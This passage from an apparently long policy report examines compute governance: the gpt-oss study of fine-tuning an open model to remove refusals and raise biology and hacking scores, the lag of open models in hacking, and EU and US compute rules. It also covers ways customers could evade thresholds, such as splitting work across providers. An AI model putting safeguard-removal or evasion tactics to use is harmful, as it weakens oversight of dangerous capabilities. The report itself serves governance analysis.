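Part of the improvement in biology came from the model no longer refusing to answer. The released version scored zero on one set of long-form questions because it refused them, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. Fine-tuning also improved the model's knowledge and its use of the browser. The fine-tuned version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and trailed it on the others. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528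 with a browser. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that task.

Fine-tuning did much less for hacking. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error. Without hints, neither the fine-tuned model nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 percent of the professional set. That might be practical for someone privately searching a program's source code for flaws, but so many attempts against a live system would be easy to detect. The original model never refused on these tests, so refusals had not been limiting its scores. Most failures came from weakness in general agent skills, such as managing time and sticking with promising approaches, and OpenAI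 had already trained the model extensively on those skills.

An internal OpenAI panel reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then released the parameters. Outside review is valuable here because OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion. METR (2025) reviewed the fine-tuning method but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

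The study may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their agent tools were simple, and that further pretraining on material OpenAI had filtered out might add more than reinforcement learning did. They had some evidence against this last possibility, since OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way, did no better in biology than its general ability would predict. The comparison with other open models is also uneven, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own.

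Good data may matter more than chips. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized datasets improved performance as much as increasing pretraining compute a thousandfold would have. Wallace and colleagues thought that assembling some of their biology data required more expertise than a novice has. If expert data is the main constraint, a compute provider will learn little from its records about how dangerous a fine-tuning job is.

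Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model as one way to get frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold. The gpt-oss study gives this only limited support. The model fine-tuned with OpenAI's own methods and a large budget roughly matched o3 in biology and trailed it in hacking, and o3 was not the most capable model of its time. Fine-tuning brought out more of the base model's existing capabilities, particularly where refusals had hidden them, but did not make up for those it lacked.

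### What a fine-tuner starts from in 2026

If the base model sets the limit, it matters how good open models have become. AISI estimates that they lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On longer simulated network attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it covers only a few networks.

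Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports a similar lag for hacking and a shorter one for general ability. The general-ability lag is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on this index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

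| Measure | Open model tested | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, general index, May 2026 | Best open models since January | 4 on average |

The general figure for how far open models lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosts that may serve open models badly.

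On AISI's measure, the hacking gap between open and closed models has narrowed from a range of 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

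A fine-tuner in late 2026 starts with a much stronger model than Wallace and colleagues did. Forkast reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17, on average, of AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. Without fine-tuning, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's fine-tuned model could not finish even the easy networks in OpenAI's own tests without hints, though the results are not directly comparable because the networks were different. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped, at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

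OpenAI's reassuring result therefore does not apply to these models. Newer models have been overcoming the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss-120b in hacking, and training aimed at hacking may improve an agent more when it no longer loses track of its work. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Repeating the OpenAI study on a model like Kimi K3 would be much more informative about current risk.

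### The EU's one-third criterion

Commerce's 2024 proposed rule left it unclear when fine-tuning counted as training a large model. The EU AI Act raises a similar question because it places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

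The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain on 15 trillion tokens. A modifier would have to use more than 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to full fine-tuning on 5 trillion tokens. The job with 100 million tokens uses one fifty-thousandth of that.

A modifier who does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a fixed number instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The table applies each version to full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model.

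| Original training compute | Criterion in FLOP | Tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |
| Unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion |
| Unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 trillion |

For a model without systemic risk, not knowing the original training compute can thus lower the threshold by a factor of more than 60. This should rarely happen with a well-documented model, because the guidelines explain how to estimate training compute.

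None of the three smaller jobs in the earlier table would reach even the lowest of these figures, but the seven-figure budget might. At 40 percent utilization, 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.5 million H100-hours, or $2.9 million at $2 an hour. At 10 percent, it takes four times as long and costs nearly $12 million. Models that took less compute to train have a proportionally lower threshold. If the original run used 2 million H100-hours, an equally efficient modifier would meet the criterion after about 670,000, at a cost of $1.3 million. The Commission wrote that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and called it "primarily forward-looking".

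The Commission chose a ratio because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. A ratio makes sense for deciding who should document a substantially new model, but it is a poor test for the loss of safeguards, which can change a model's risk with a tiny fraction of the compute. Since the criterion is only indicative, a regulator could argue that a small fine-tuning job had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page summarizing the rules, confirms that the guidelines are not legally binding, though they guide the use of the enforcement powers that took effect on August 2, 2026.

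A modifier who becomes a provider must document the modification, summarize the new training data and have a copyright policy for it, with some exemptions for open-source releases. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and then assess and reduce the new version's risks. These duties apply only if the modifier puts the model on the EU market, which can include using it internally to provide a service to others. They probably would not apply to a criminal group that fine-tunes a model for its own attacks, and such a group would be unlikely to notify anyone even if they did.

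These duties also fall on the modifier, whatever chips it rents. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer uploads its model to a repository hosted by another company and remains the provider. A company that only rents out chips has even less to do with the model. This criterion doesn't require it to identify the customer or calculate the original model's compute, and its billing records would show only the compute the customer used.

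## Choosing the quantity that triggers verification

A company that rents out chips knows how many chips each customer has and for how long, but often not what the customer is running on them. This limits the triggers it can use, meaning the conditions that bring a customer or workload under a duty to verify or report. Laws and proposals have used, or could use, five kinds of trigger.

### Five triggers

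In these formulas, n is the number of chips, p is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, u is utilization (the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve), and t is time in seconds.

| Trigger | Applies when | What the provider must know | Workloads it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | n × p × u × t for one training run passes a threshold | Chip-hours, and which of them belong to the run | Pretraining, and very large fine-tuning jobs |
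| Cumulative | n × p × u × t for all work in a period passes a threshold | Chip-hours and chip type | Pretraining, fine-tuning and inference |
| Capacity | n × p at any one time passes a threshold | Number and type of chips | Pretraining, fine-tuning and inference |
| Model | The customer runs or alters a model on a list | Which model the customer is using | Fine-tuning and inference |
| Account | The customer opens an account | Who the customer is | Pretraining, fine-tuning and inference |

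*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates a customer's compute as n × p × u × t. A training trigger counts only the chip time used in a single run. A developer can calculate this from the size of its model and dataset, but a provider has to start from the bill, and a customer who rents 1,000 chips for six months may have trained one large model or twenty small ones. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a submission to the Commerce Department, treats the billed total as the most a customer could have used in one run, which makes it a useful first filter.

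Fine-tuning jobs would rarely reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on their own. If the rule also counted the compute used to train the original model, even a tiny job could exceed it.

A cumulative trigger avoids these questions because all work counts. It needs a fixed period, since a total that never resets would eventually trigger verification for any regular customer. It also needs a rule for utilization. Providers that don't monitor their chips closely can't measure it, so a regulator would probably have to choose a standard value.

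A provider can apply a capacity trigger before the customer has run anything, because the order specifies the chips. The revoked US order's capacity trigger covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Reaching that computing speed takes about 100,000 H100s. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 uses a far lower threshold of 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), or about 750 H100s. TPP multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so without this adjustment the same chip would have two capacities.

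For a model trigger, a regulator could publish a list of models or define one by training compute or test scores. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests covering models pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, that their developers had trained further to benefit from heavy inference. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, so this definition would cover it only after this extra training. Ord saw this as a possible way to keep training thresholds useful. Adding inference compute to the threshold would be harder, because whether a model passed it would depend on how people used it.

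A provider that hosts a model and sells access to it knows which model the customer is using, while one that rents out bare machines has to rely on the customer's word or inspect the customer's files. It could compare those files with digital fingerprints of the listed models, but changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, and fine-tuning can change billions. A model still in pretraining wouldn't match either, because it isn't on any list.

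An account trigger requires no measurement of compute. Commerce's proposed identification duty worked this way for foreign customers. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026) includes a similar condition with no minimum amount of compute. The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorized parties from using them remotely.

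### Comparing inference with training compute

Caputo proposes a trigger that combines a cumulative count with knowledge of the model. Cloud providers would track how much compute goes into running a model and compare it with the compute that went into training it. When inference exceeded training compute by a set margin, the provider would tell a regulator, who could investigate. Providers would not have to report spending that was authorized or came from a trusted party. The condition can be written as a ratio:

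- Report if inference FLOP ÷ training FLOP > k

Caputo does not propose a value for k. The approximations from the first section show how the ratio would behave:

- (2 × parameters × tokens processed) ÷ (6 × parameters × training tokens) = tokens processed ÷ (3 × training tokens)

The number of parameters cancels out, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches a ratio of 1 at the 45 trillion tokens calculated earlier, whether it has 7 billion parameters or 700 billion. The smaller model needs a hundredth of the compute to reach that ratio, so a customer with a fixed number of chips would reach the limit about a hundred times sooner with it, even though the larger model is probably more capable.

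The ratio also doesn't show whether a model is using more compute per request or serving more requests. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) separate the inference compute used per request from the total used to serve all users. The capability gains described earlier come from using more compute on each task, but the ratio rises just as much if that compute instead answers simple questions from more people. A busy translation service could exceed a threshold based on the ratio, while one of AISI's 50-million-token hacking runs would add only about a millionth to the ratio of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

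Pistillo and Villalobos focus on compute per request. They expect inference compute to grow with roughly the square root of training compute if a developer balances model size and training data efficiently. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then use about 10^11 FLOP per request, and they would count 10^14 as three orders of magnitude above the efficient level. But such a model spends roughly 10^11 FLOP on a single token, so an ordinary answer of a thousand tokens reaches 10^14. A trigger based on this measure would need a more realistic baseline. A company that only rents out chips also could not measure compute per request, because it does not see individual requests.

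To apply Caputo's ratio, a provider has to know much more about the customer's work than it would to apply a training trigger. With a training trigger of 10^26 FLOP, the provider mainly has to recognize that a very large training run is under way, and Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen organizations that trained at that scale. The ratio requires the provider to separate inference from other work, identify the model, and find out how much compute it took to train, which developers of proprietary models often keep secret. If the customer runs several models, the provider must also divide the chip-hours among them. If many customers run the same open-weight model, the regulator has to decide whether to add their use together.

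Caputo acknowledges that this would be more intrusive than looking for large training runs, and that it might not work if dangerous uses don't need an unusual amount of compute. Goemans and colleagues think monitoring for unusual inference use could in principle work for tasks that are prone to misuse and benefit from a lot of inference, such as finding vulnerabilities in code. Ansari notes that privacy problems are more serious for inference than for training, because monitoring individual queries reveals what a model's users are doing.

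### One customer under all five triggers

Suppose a customer rents 64 H100s for 30 days, or 46,080 chip-hours, and achieves 40 percent utilization:

- 64 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

Heim and Egan estimated that reaching 10^26 FLOP in 60 days would take 48,000 H100s at the same utilization, which is 1,500 times as much chip time. The customer's bill comes to about $92,000 at $2 per chip-hour, or $230,000 at the $5 that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023. Very different kinds of work could lie behind it:

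| Work on 64 H100s for 30 days | Utilization | FLOP performed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model with 7 billion parameters | 40% | 6.6 × 10^22 | A small model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens |
| Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model | 40% | 6.6 × 10^22 | An existing model trained on another 158 billion tokens |
| Running a model with 50 billion active parameters | 10% | 1.7 × 10^22 | 166 billion tokens, or about 1,280 agents working all month |

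The fine-tuning job is unusually large, but about ten of the reinforcement learning jobs from the previous section would take up the same month. All these customers pay the same amount, but the inference customer, who runs agents, performs only a quarter as many operations as the customer training a new model. A provider that assumed 40 percent utilization for everyone would overstate the inference customer's compute by a factor of four.

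The next table applies each trigger to this customer, using the thresholds mentioned so far.

| Trigger | The customer's figure | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP if it trains or fine-tunes one model, zero if it runs one | 10^26 FLOP | Not caught |
| Cumulative | 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP in the month at an assumed 40% | 10^26 FLOP | Not caught |
| Capacity | 6.4 × 10^16 operations per second, or about 1 million TPP | 10^20 operations per second, or 12 million TPP | Not caught by either |
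| Model | The model it runs or fine-tunes | A place on the list | Caught only if the model is listed |
| Account | One account | One account | Caught |

At this rate, the customer would take more than 120 years to accumulate 10^26 FLOP. A cumulative trigger would need a far lower threshold to catch this customer, and whether the rental exceeded that threshold could depend on the assumed utilization. With a threshold of 10^23 FLOP per month, for example, the customer would be under the limit at 40 percent utilization. If the provider assumed peak speed, the same rental would count as 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP and exceed the limit.

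With a capacity threshold this low, customers could also avoid verification by buying gaming GPUs instead of using a compute provider. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have as much computing power as 33 H100s, so about 194 would match this customer's 64 H100s. The comparison doesn't cover memory or the connections between chips, so gaming GPUs might still be less practical for large models.

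### Dividing the work

Customers can avoid any compute threshold by dividing their work among accounts or providers. This is harder with training, which works best in one closely connected cluster, though Caputo expects advances in distributed computing to make training easier to divide. Inference is already easy to divide because copies of a model working on separate tasks do not need to communicate. A customer who wants 1,500 H100s for inference could rent 500 from each of three providers and stay below 12 million TPP with each.

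Customers can also avoid a capacity trigger by working more slowly. Baker and colleagues point out that a smaller cluster can typically do the same work as a slightly larger one given slightly more time. With 700 H100s at 40 percent utilization, a customer could pretrain the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples in under nine months without reaching 12 million TPP. A cumulative trigger with a long enough period would count all this work.

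When a customer splits its usage across several accounts, the usual remedy is to add together the usage of accounts with the same beneficial owner. Under the 25 percent test that Egan and Heim adopted, a company with five equal partners would have no beneficial owner by shareholding, so the provider would have to work out who controls it. Customers can also use shell companies to conceal their ownership. Avellar and Grunewald recommend tools that search corporate filings for concealed links, but they rate these enhanced checks as only moderately effective and unsuitable for ongoing monitoring.

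Adding up accounts by owner is also circular, because the provider has to know who owns the small accounts before it can tell that together they exceed the threshold. If it collects ownership information only from customers above the threshold, it will miss those who split their work to stay below it. A compute threshold can therefore be effective against splitting only if the provider does some checks on every customer.

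Heim and Egan suggested using private set intersection to identify customers who approach the threshold while spreading their work over several providers. This cryptographic method lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. But a customer who divides work equally among ten providers could exceed the threshold overall while using little more than 10 percent of it at each, well below the 50 percent at which Heim and Egan wanted the first warning.

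They also proposed that providers tell the government every six months how much compute they supply to each region. This might reveal a surge in small rentals from one country, though not which accounts belonged together. Sending the information only to the government could ease antitrust concerns. There is also a precedent for sharing between competitors, since US antitrust authorities have said that well-designed exchanges of cyber-threat information are unlikely to be a problem. But none of this would reveal chips that the customer owns or rents from a provider outside the scheme.

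### Keeping the threshold current

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time. If they halved that compute every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in three years, well under a threshold of 10^26. Developers are also using more compute and chips are getting faster, so a fixed threshold covers more customers every year, which is a reason to raise it.

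Ansari's hardware paper reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. Ansari also cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. If the growth rate holds, this tenfold increase would make up for only about 20 months of growth. The EU AI Act allows revisions to the threshold but has no formula for adjusting it automatically. Capacity thresholds have a similar problem, because if chips become four times as fast, a quarter as many reach the same limit.

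Egan and Heim recommended regular reviews that could lower the threshold as training became more efficient or raise it as society became better at managing the risks. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want a way to halt dangerous training runs and suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold. They point out that the European Commission can already update its figure through delegated acts, which do not need full parliamentary approval. They propose using a broad set of capability tests to choose the new number. If a model reached a given score with less training compute than earlier models needed, regulators could lower the threshold.

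Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that current tests are imprecise and would require a substantial safety margin. A model's score also depends on how many tokens it may use, so the tests would need a fixed token budget. Otherwise, regulators could mistake heavier token use at run time for more efficient training. A list of models would also need frequent updates to cover major open-weight releases.

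### Customers with ordinary reasons to exceed it

Egan and Heim expected few customers to be near their threshold because frontier training was rare. With inference, many legitimate customers may exceed any threshold low enough to be useful. A popular chatbot or a drug company running molecular simulations can use thousands of chips without posing unusual risk. An identity check is a minor burden for an established company, which can usually provide the documents once and update them when its ownership changes. But requiring a report for every month in which a customer exceeds the threshold would produce repeated reports about the same lawful businesses.

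Caputo's exemption for authorized or trusted customers would reduce these reports, but someone would have to decide whom to trust and check whether trusted customers were reselling their access. Hardware could offer another way to clear customers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which secure hardware produces receipts for the work done on a set of chips. A customer could use the receipts to prove that they account for the chips' full capacity and that none of the work contributed to a large training run. A company that used its chips only for simulations could prove that it had run no AI workloads that month, without revealing the details.

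Compute accounting could let regulators set a low cumulative threshold and then clear customers who exceeded it for ordinary reasons, but it is not ready for general use. Ansari classifies the hardware needed to measure compute securely on the chip as requiring research and development. One estimate Ansari cites is that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop this hardware, and that it would take another four years to become widespread.

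### Matching the trigger to the purpose

A training trigger is best for early warning of new frontier models, because the few organizations that train them need so much compute that providers can identify likely cases from billing records. For large-scale inference, a capacity trigger lets the provider check the customer before the work begins. Adding a cumulative trigger would catch customers who use fewer chips for longer. Both triggers also apply to pretraining and fine-tuning, and the provider does not have to determine which kind of work the customer is doing.

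Neither helps much with small, high-risk jobs, such as removing a model's safeguards or using it for a few long hacking runs. A model trigger could single out the models that make these jobs dangerous, and it is practical for companies that host the models themselves. On rented machines where the provider cannot see the model, only an account trigger reliably covers customers running these jobs. It gives investigators a name if something goes wrong, but little warning beforehand.

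Egan and Heim saw an opportunity to combine light identity checks for all accounts with full due diligence above a compute threshold. They had frontier training in mind, but a version that covered fine-tuning and inference could base the threshold for full due diligence on capacity and cumulative compute. The basic checks would need to identify beneficial owners so that providers could add up compute across accounts with the same owner.

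## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

The United States now has a capacity trigger for one group of customers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a license for foreign data centers to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. It took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments. It combines a compute threshold with ownership checks on customers of any size, much as Egan and Heim suggested for frontier training, but it also covers running models.

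A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Law firms put the number of embargoed countries at 22 or 24.

### From training guidance to a capacity threshold

In October 2023, BIS extended its chip controls to exports "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, even if the chips went to another country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centers there rented computing power to Chinese companies. These companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent them.

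The Biden administration published a much broader measure in January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled exports of the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the control on weights.

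In May 2025, BIS also issued the policy statement on training mentioned earlier. Mondaq adds that a foreign company could end up on the Entity List for training a model for a Chinese company, if the model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The new rule differs in several ways:

| | May 2025 guidance | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Warning about existing controls | New license requirement |
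| Customer's work | Training AI models | Any work except commercial recommender systems |
| Size | Closer scrutiny of data centers above 10 megawatts | More than 12 million TPP for restricted companies |
| Military purpose | The reason for the warning | Not part of the test |

The training warning did not apply to a Chinese company that rented foreign chips only to run a finished model. Under the new rule, the same rental needs a license if it is large enough.

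### What triggers the license requirement

Under section 744.24, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center if the supplier knows that the data center gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The requirement covers exports from the United States, reexports between foreign countries, and "in-country transfers", where chips change hands or are put to a different use within one foreign country.

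BIS decides applications for remote access case by case. Direct sales to restricted companies still face a presumption of denial, with an exception for some lower-performance chips, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get approval to rent advanced chips than to buy them.

The trigger depends on access, so idle chips count the same as chips in use. The wording that law firms quote also sets no minimum period of access. On its face, renting 800 H100s exceeds the threshold even for a weekend, and renting 700 stays within it even for three years.

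It is less clear whether a data center should combine the access of all restricted companies or count each company's separately. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a data center. On this reading, ten unrelated Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. Katten refers to a single restricted company and advises data centers to track each customer group separately, which would leave each of the ten far below the threshold.

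The rule counts capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads through physical or digital connections. Operators therefore cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips among such sites. But the rule does not combine the capacity of unrelated providers, so a customer can still divide inference among them.

The rule also leaves out data centers in the United States, because their chips were never exported. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have covered this customer, but only by requiring the provider to identify it and report any large training run.

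### What 12 million TPP can do

*BIS Buys a New Toaster* converts the threshold into hardware using manufacturers' performance figures. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them come to just over 12 million:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
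| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

An installation of 758 H100s is small for a cloud company. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the installation draws about 1.1 megawatts, roughly a ninth of the size that BIS singled out for scrutiny in 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule had a low-volume exception that would have let one buyer receive 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, a year without a license. That exception limited a year's shipments to one buyer, while the new rule limits restricted companies' access at any given time, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

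The next table shows what 758 H100s can do, assuming 40 percent utilization for training and 10 percent for inference. The fine-tuning jobs and agents come from the earlier examples.

| Work on 758 H100s | Time or output |
|---|---|
| Training run of 10^26 FLOP | 10.5 years |
| Pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 8 months |
| Fine-tuning with OpenAI's assumed seven-figure budget | 4 weeks to 9 months |
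| Reinforcement learning with 640,000 attempts | 6 hours |
| Running a model with 50 billion active parameters | 15,000 agents, or 65 billion tokens a day |

A restricted company at this threshold would need more than a decade to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, but it can fine-tune or serve large models immediately. Its chips have enough memory for about 42 copies of Kimi K3. In a day, they could complete about 1,300 of AISI's 50-million-token hacking runs.

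The rule therefore covers large-scale inference that a training threshold would miss. But a restricted company that stays just below the rule's own threshold can still do almost all of this without a license. The thousand agents in the earlier example need less than 7 percent of that threshold. A limit this high mainly constrains companies building large AI services.

### What sellers and data centers must find out

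Under a note to section 744.24, a chip supplier that wants to sell servers to a data center in Norway, for example, is expected to obtain information about the data center's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. These checks must cover whether any customers are under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of people or companies from the restricted places.

As in Commerce's 2024 proposal, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. If the data center lacks or refuses to provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the problem or get a license before shipping. BIS can also notify individual companies that they need a license.

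The wording that law firms quote does not exempt small customers from the ownership check. A data center may have to check who owns every customer, including those renting one chip, to satisfy its suppliers. This helps solve the split-account problem described earlier.

The ownership check is also broader than the license test. A Singapore company might have a Chinese minority investor but no parent in China. The check should reveal the investor, but the company would be restricted only if it or its ultimate parent were headquartered in a listed place. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points to signs that BIS wants companies to consider control as well as ownership when identifying the ultimate parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further, describing any company under Chinese ownership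 or control as subject to the license requirement.

If the checks turn up nothing, the supplier can ship the servers to Norway without a license. It must tell the data center in writing that later giving restricted companies more than 12 million TPP would need BIS authorization, and keep a record of this notice. If the data center signs a large Chinese customer two years later, the data center itself needs the license, even if it bought the servers secondhand and had no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers.

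Data centers that already supplied a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and WilmerHale both note that the rule does not define "significant" here, although the 12 million threshold is the obvious candidate. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licenses would lift.

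The rule separately requires licenses for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely points of diversion. That requirement has no compute threshold. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports of goods, software and technology. BIS's earlier position was that renting out computing power was not an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

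The new rule reaches rentals by regulating how companies use the chips. When a data center starts giving restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer of the chips, even if they stay in the same racks under the same owner. BIS calls the control a logical extension of its limits on physical shipments, since it already requires a license to ship advanced chips to the same companies.

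WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the 2018 act supports every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access to chips, which suggests that it saw a need for new legislation, though agencies sometimes seek laws to confirm powers they believe they already have. The requirement seems easier to defend for new shipments, where a company is exporting something and knows how the recipient will use it, than for a data center that received its chips lawfully and has only taken on a new customer.

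The bill passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but had not passed the Senate by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, was introduced in June, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), by the news agency IANS. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report to Commerce suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

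BIS also makes a claim about past conduct. In the preamble, it says that the older control on chips "for an entity" in China, now in section 744.23, always covered some remote access. In its view, a chip shipment needed a license if a restricted company was buying the chips, directly or indirectly, or would use more than half of the data center's computing power. This older test can apply where the new threshold does not, and the reverse:

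| H100s in the data center | Rented to one restricted company | TPP rented | New threshold of 12 million | Older test of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | Not exceeded | Exceeded |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Exceeded | Not exceeded |

BIS says companies in violation of the older control should disclose this voluntarily. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about earlier arrangements "contestable", and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* criticizes them as retroactive. BIS's own earlier advice supports these objections, although law firms would be expected to object because they advise the companies that could face penalties. The May 2025 statement is hard to reconcile with BIS's new account. If majority use by a Chinese company already required a license, BIS had little reason to present such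 cases merely as a warning sign of military use, although the statement also covered smaller rentals.

Nvidia has reportedly adopted a similar limit. It indicated that it would not sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live, which cites a CNBC report.

BIS is accepting comments on regulations.gov under docket BIS-2026-0628 until mid-January 2027. Law firms give the deadline as January 18 or 19, probably because the sixtieth day is a federal holiday. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity. BIS could change either in response to comments.

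### Workloads and intermediaries

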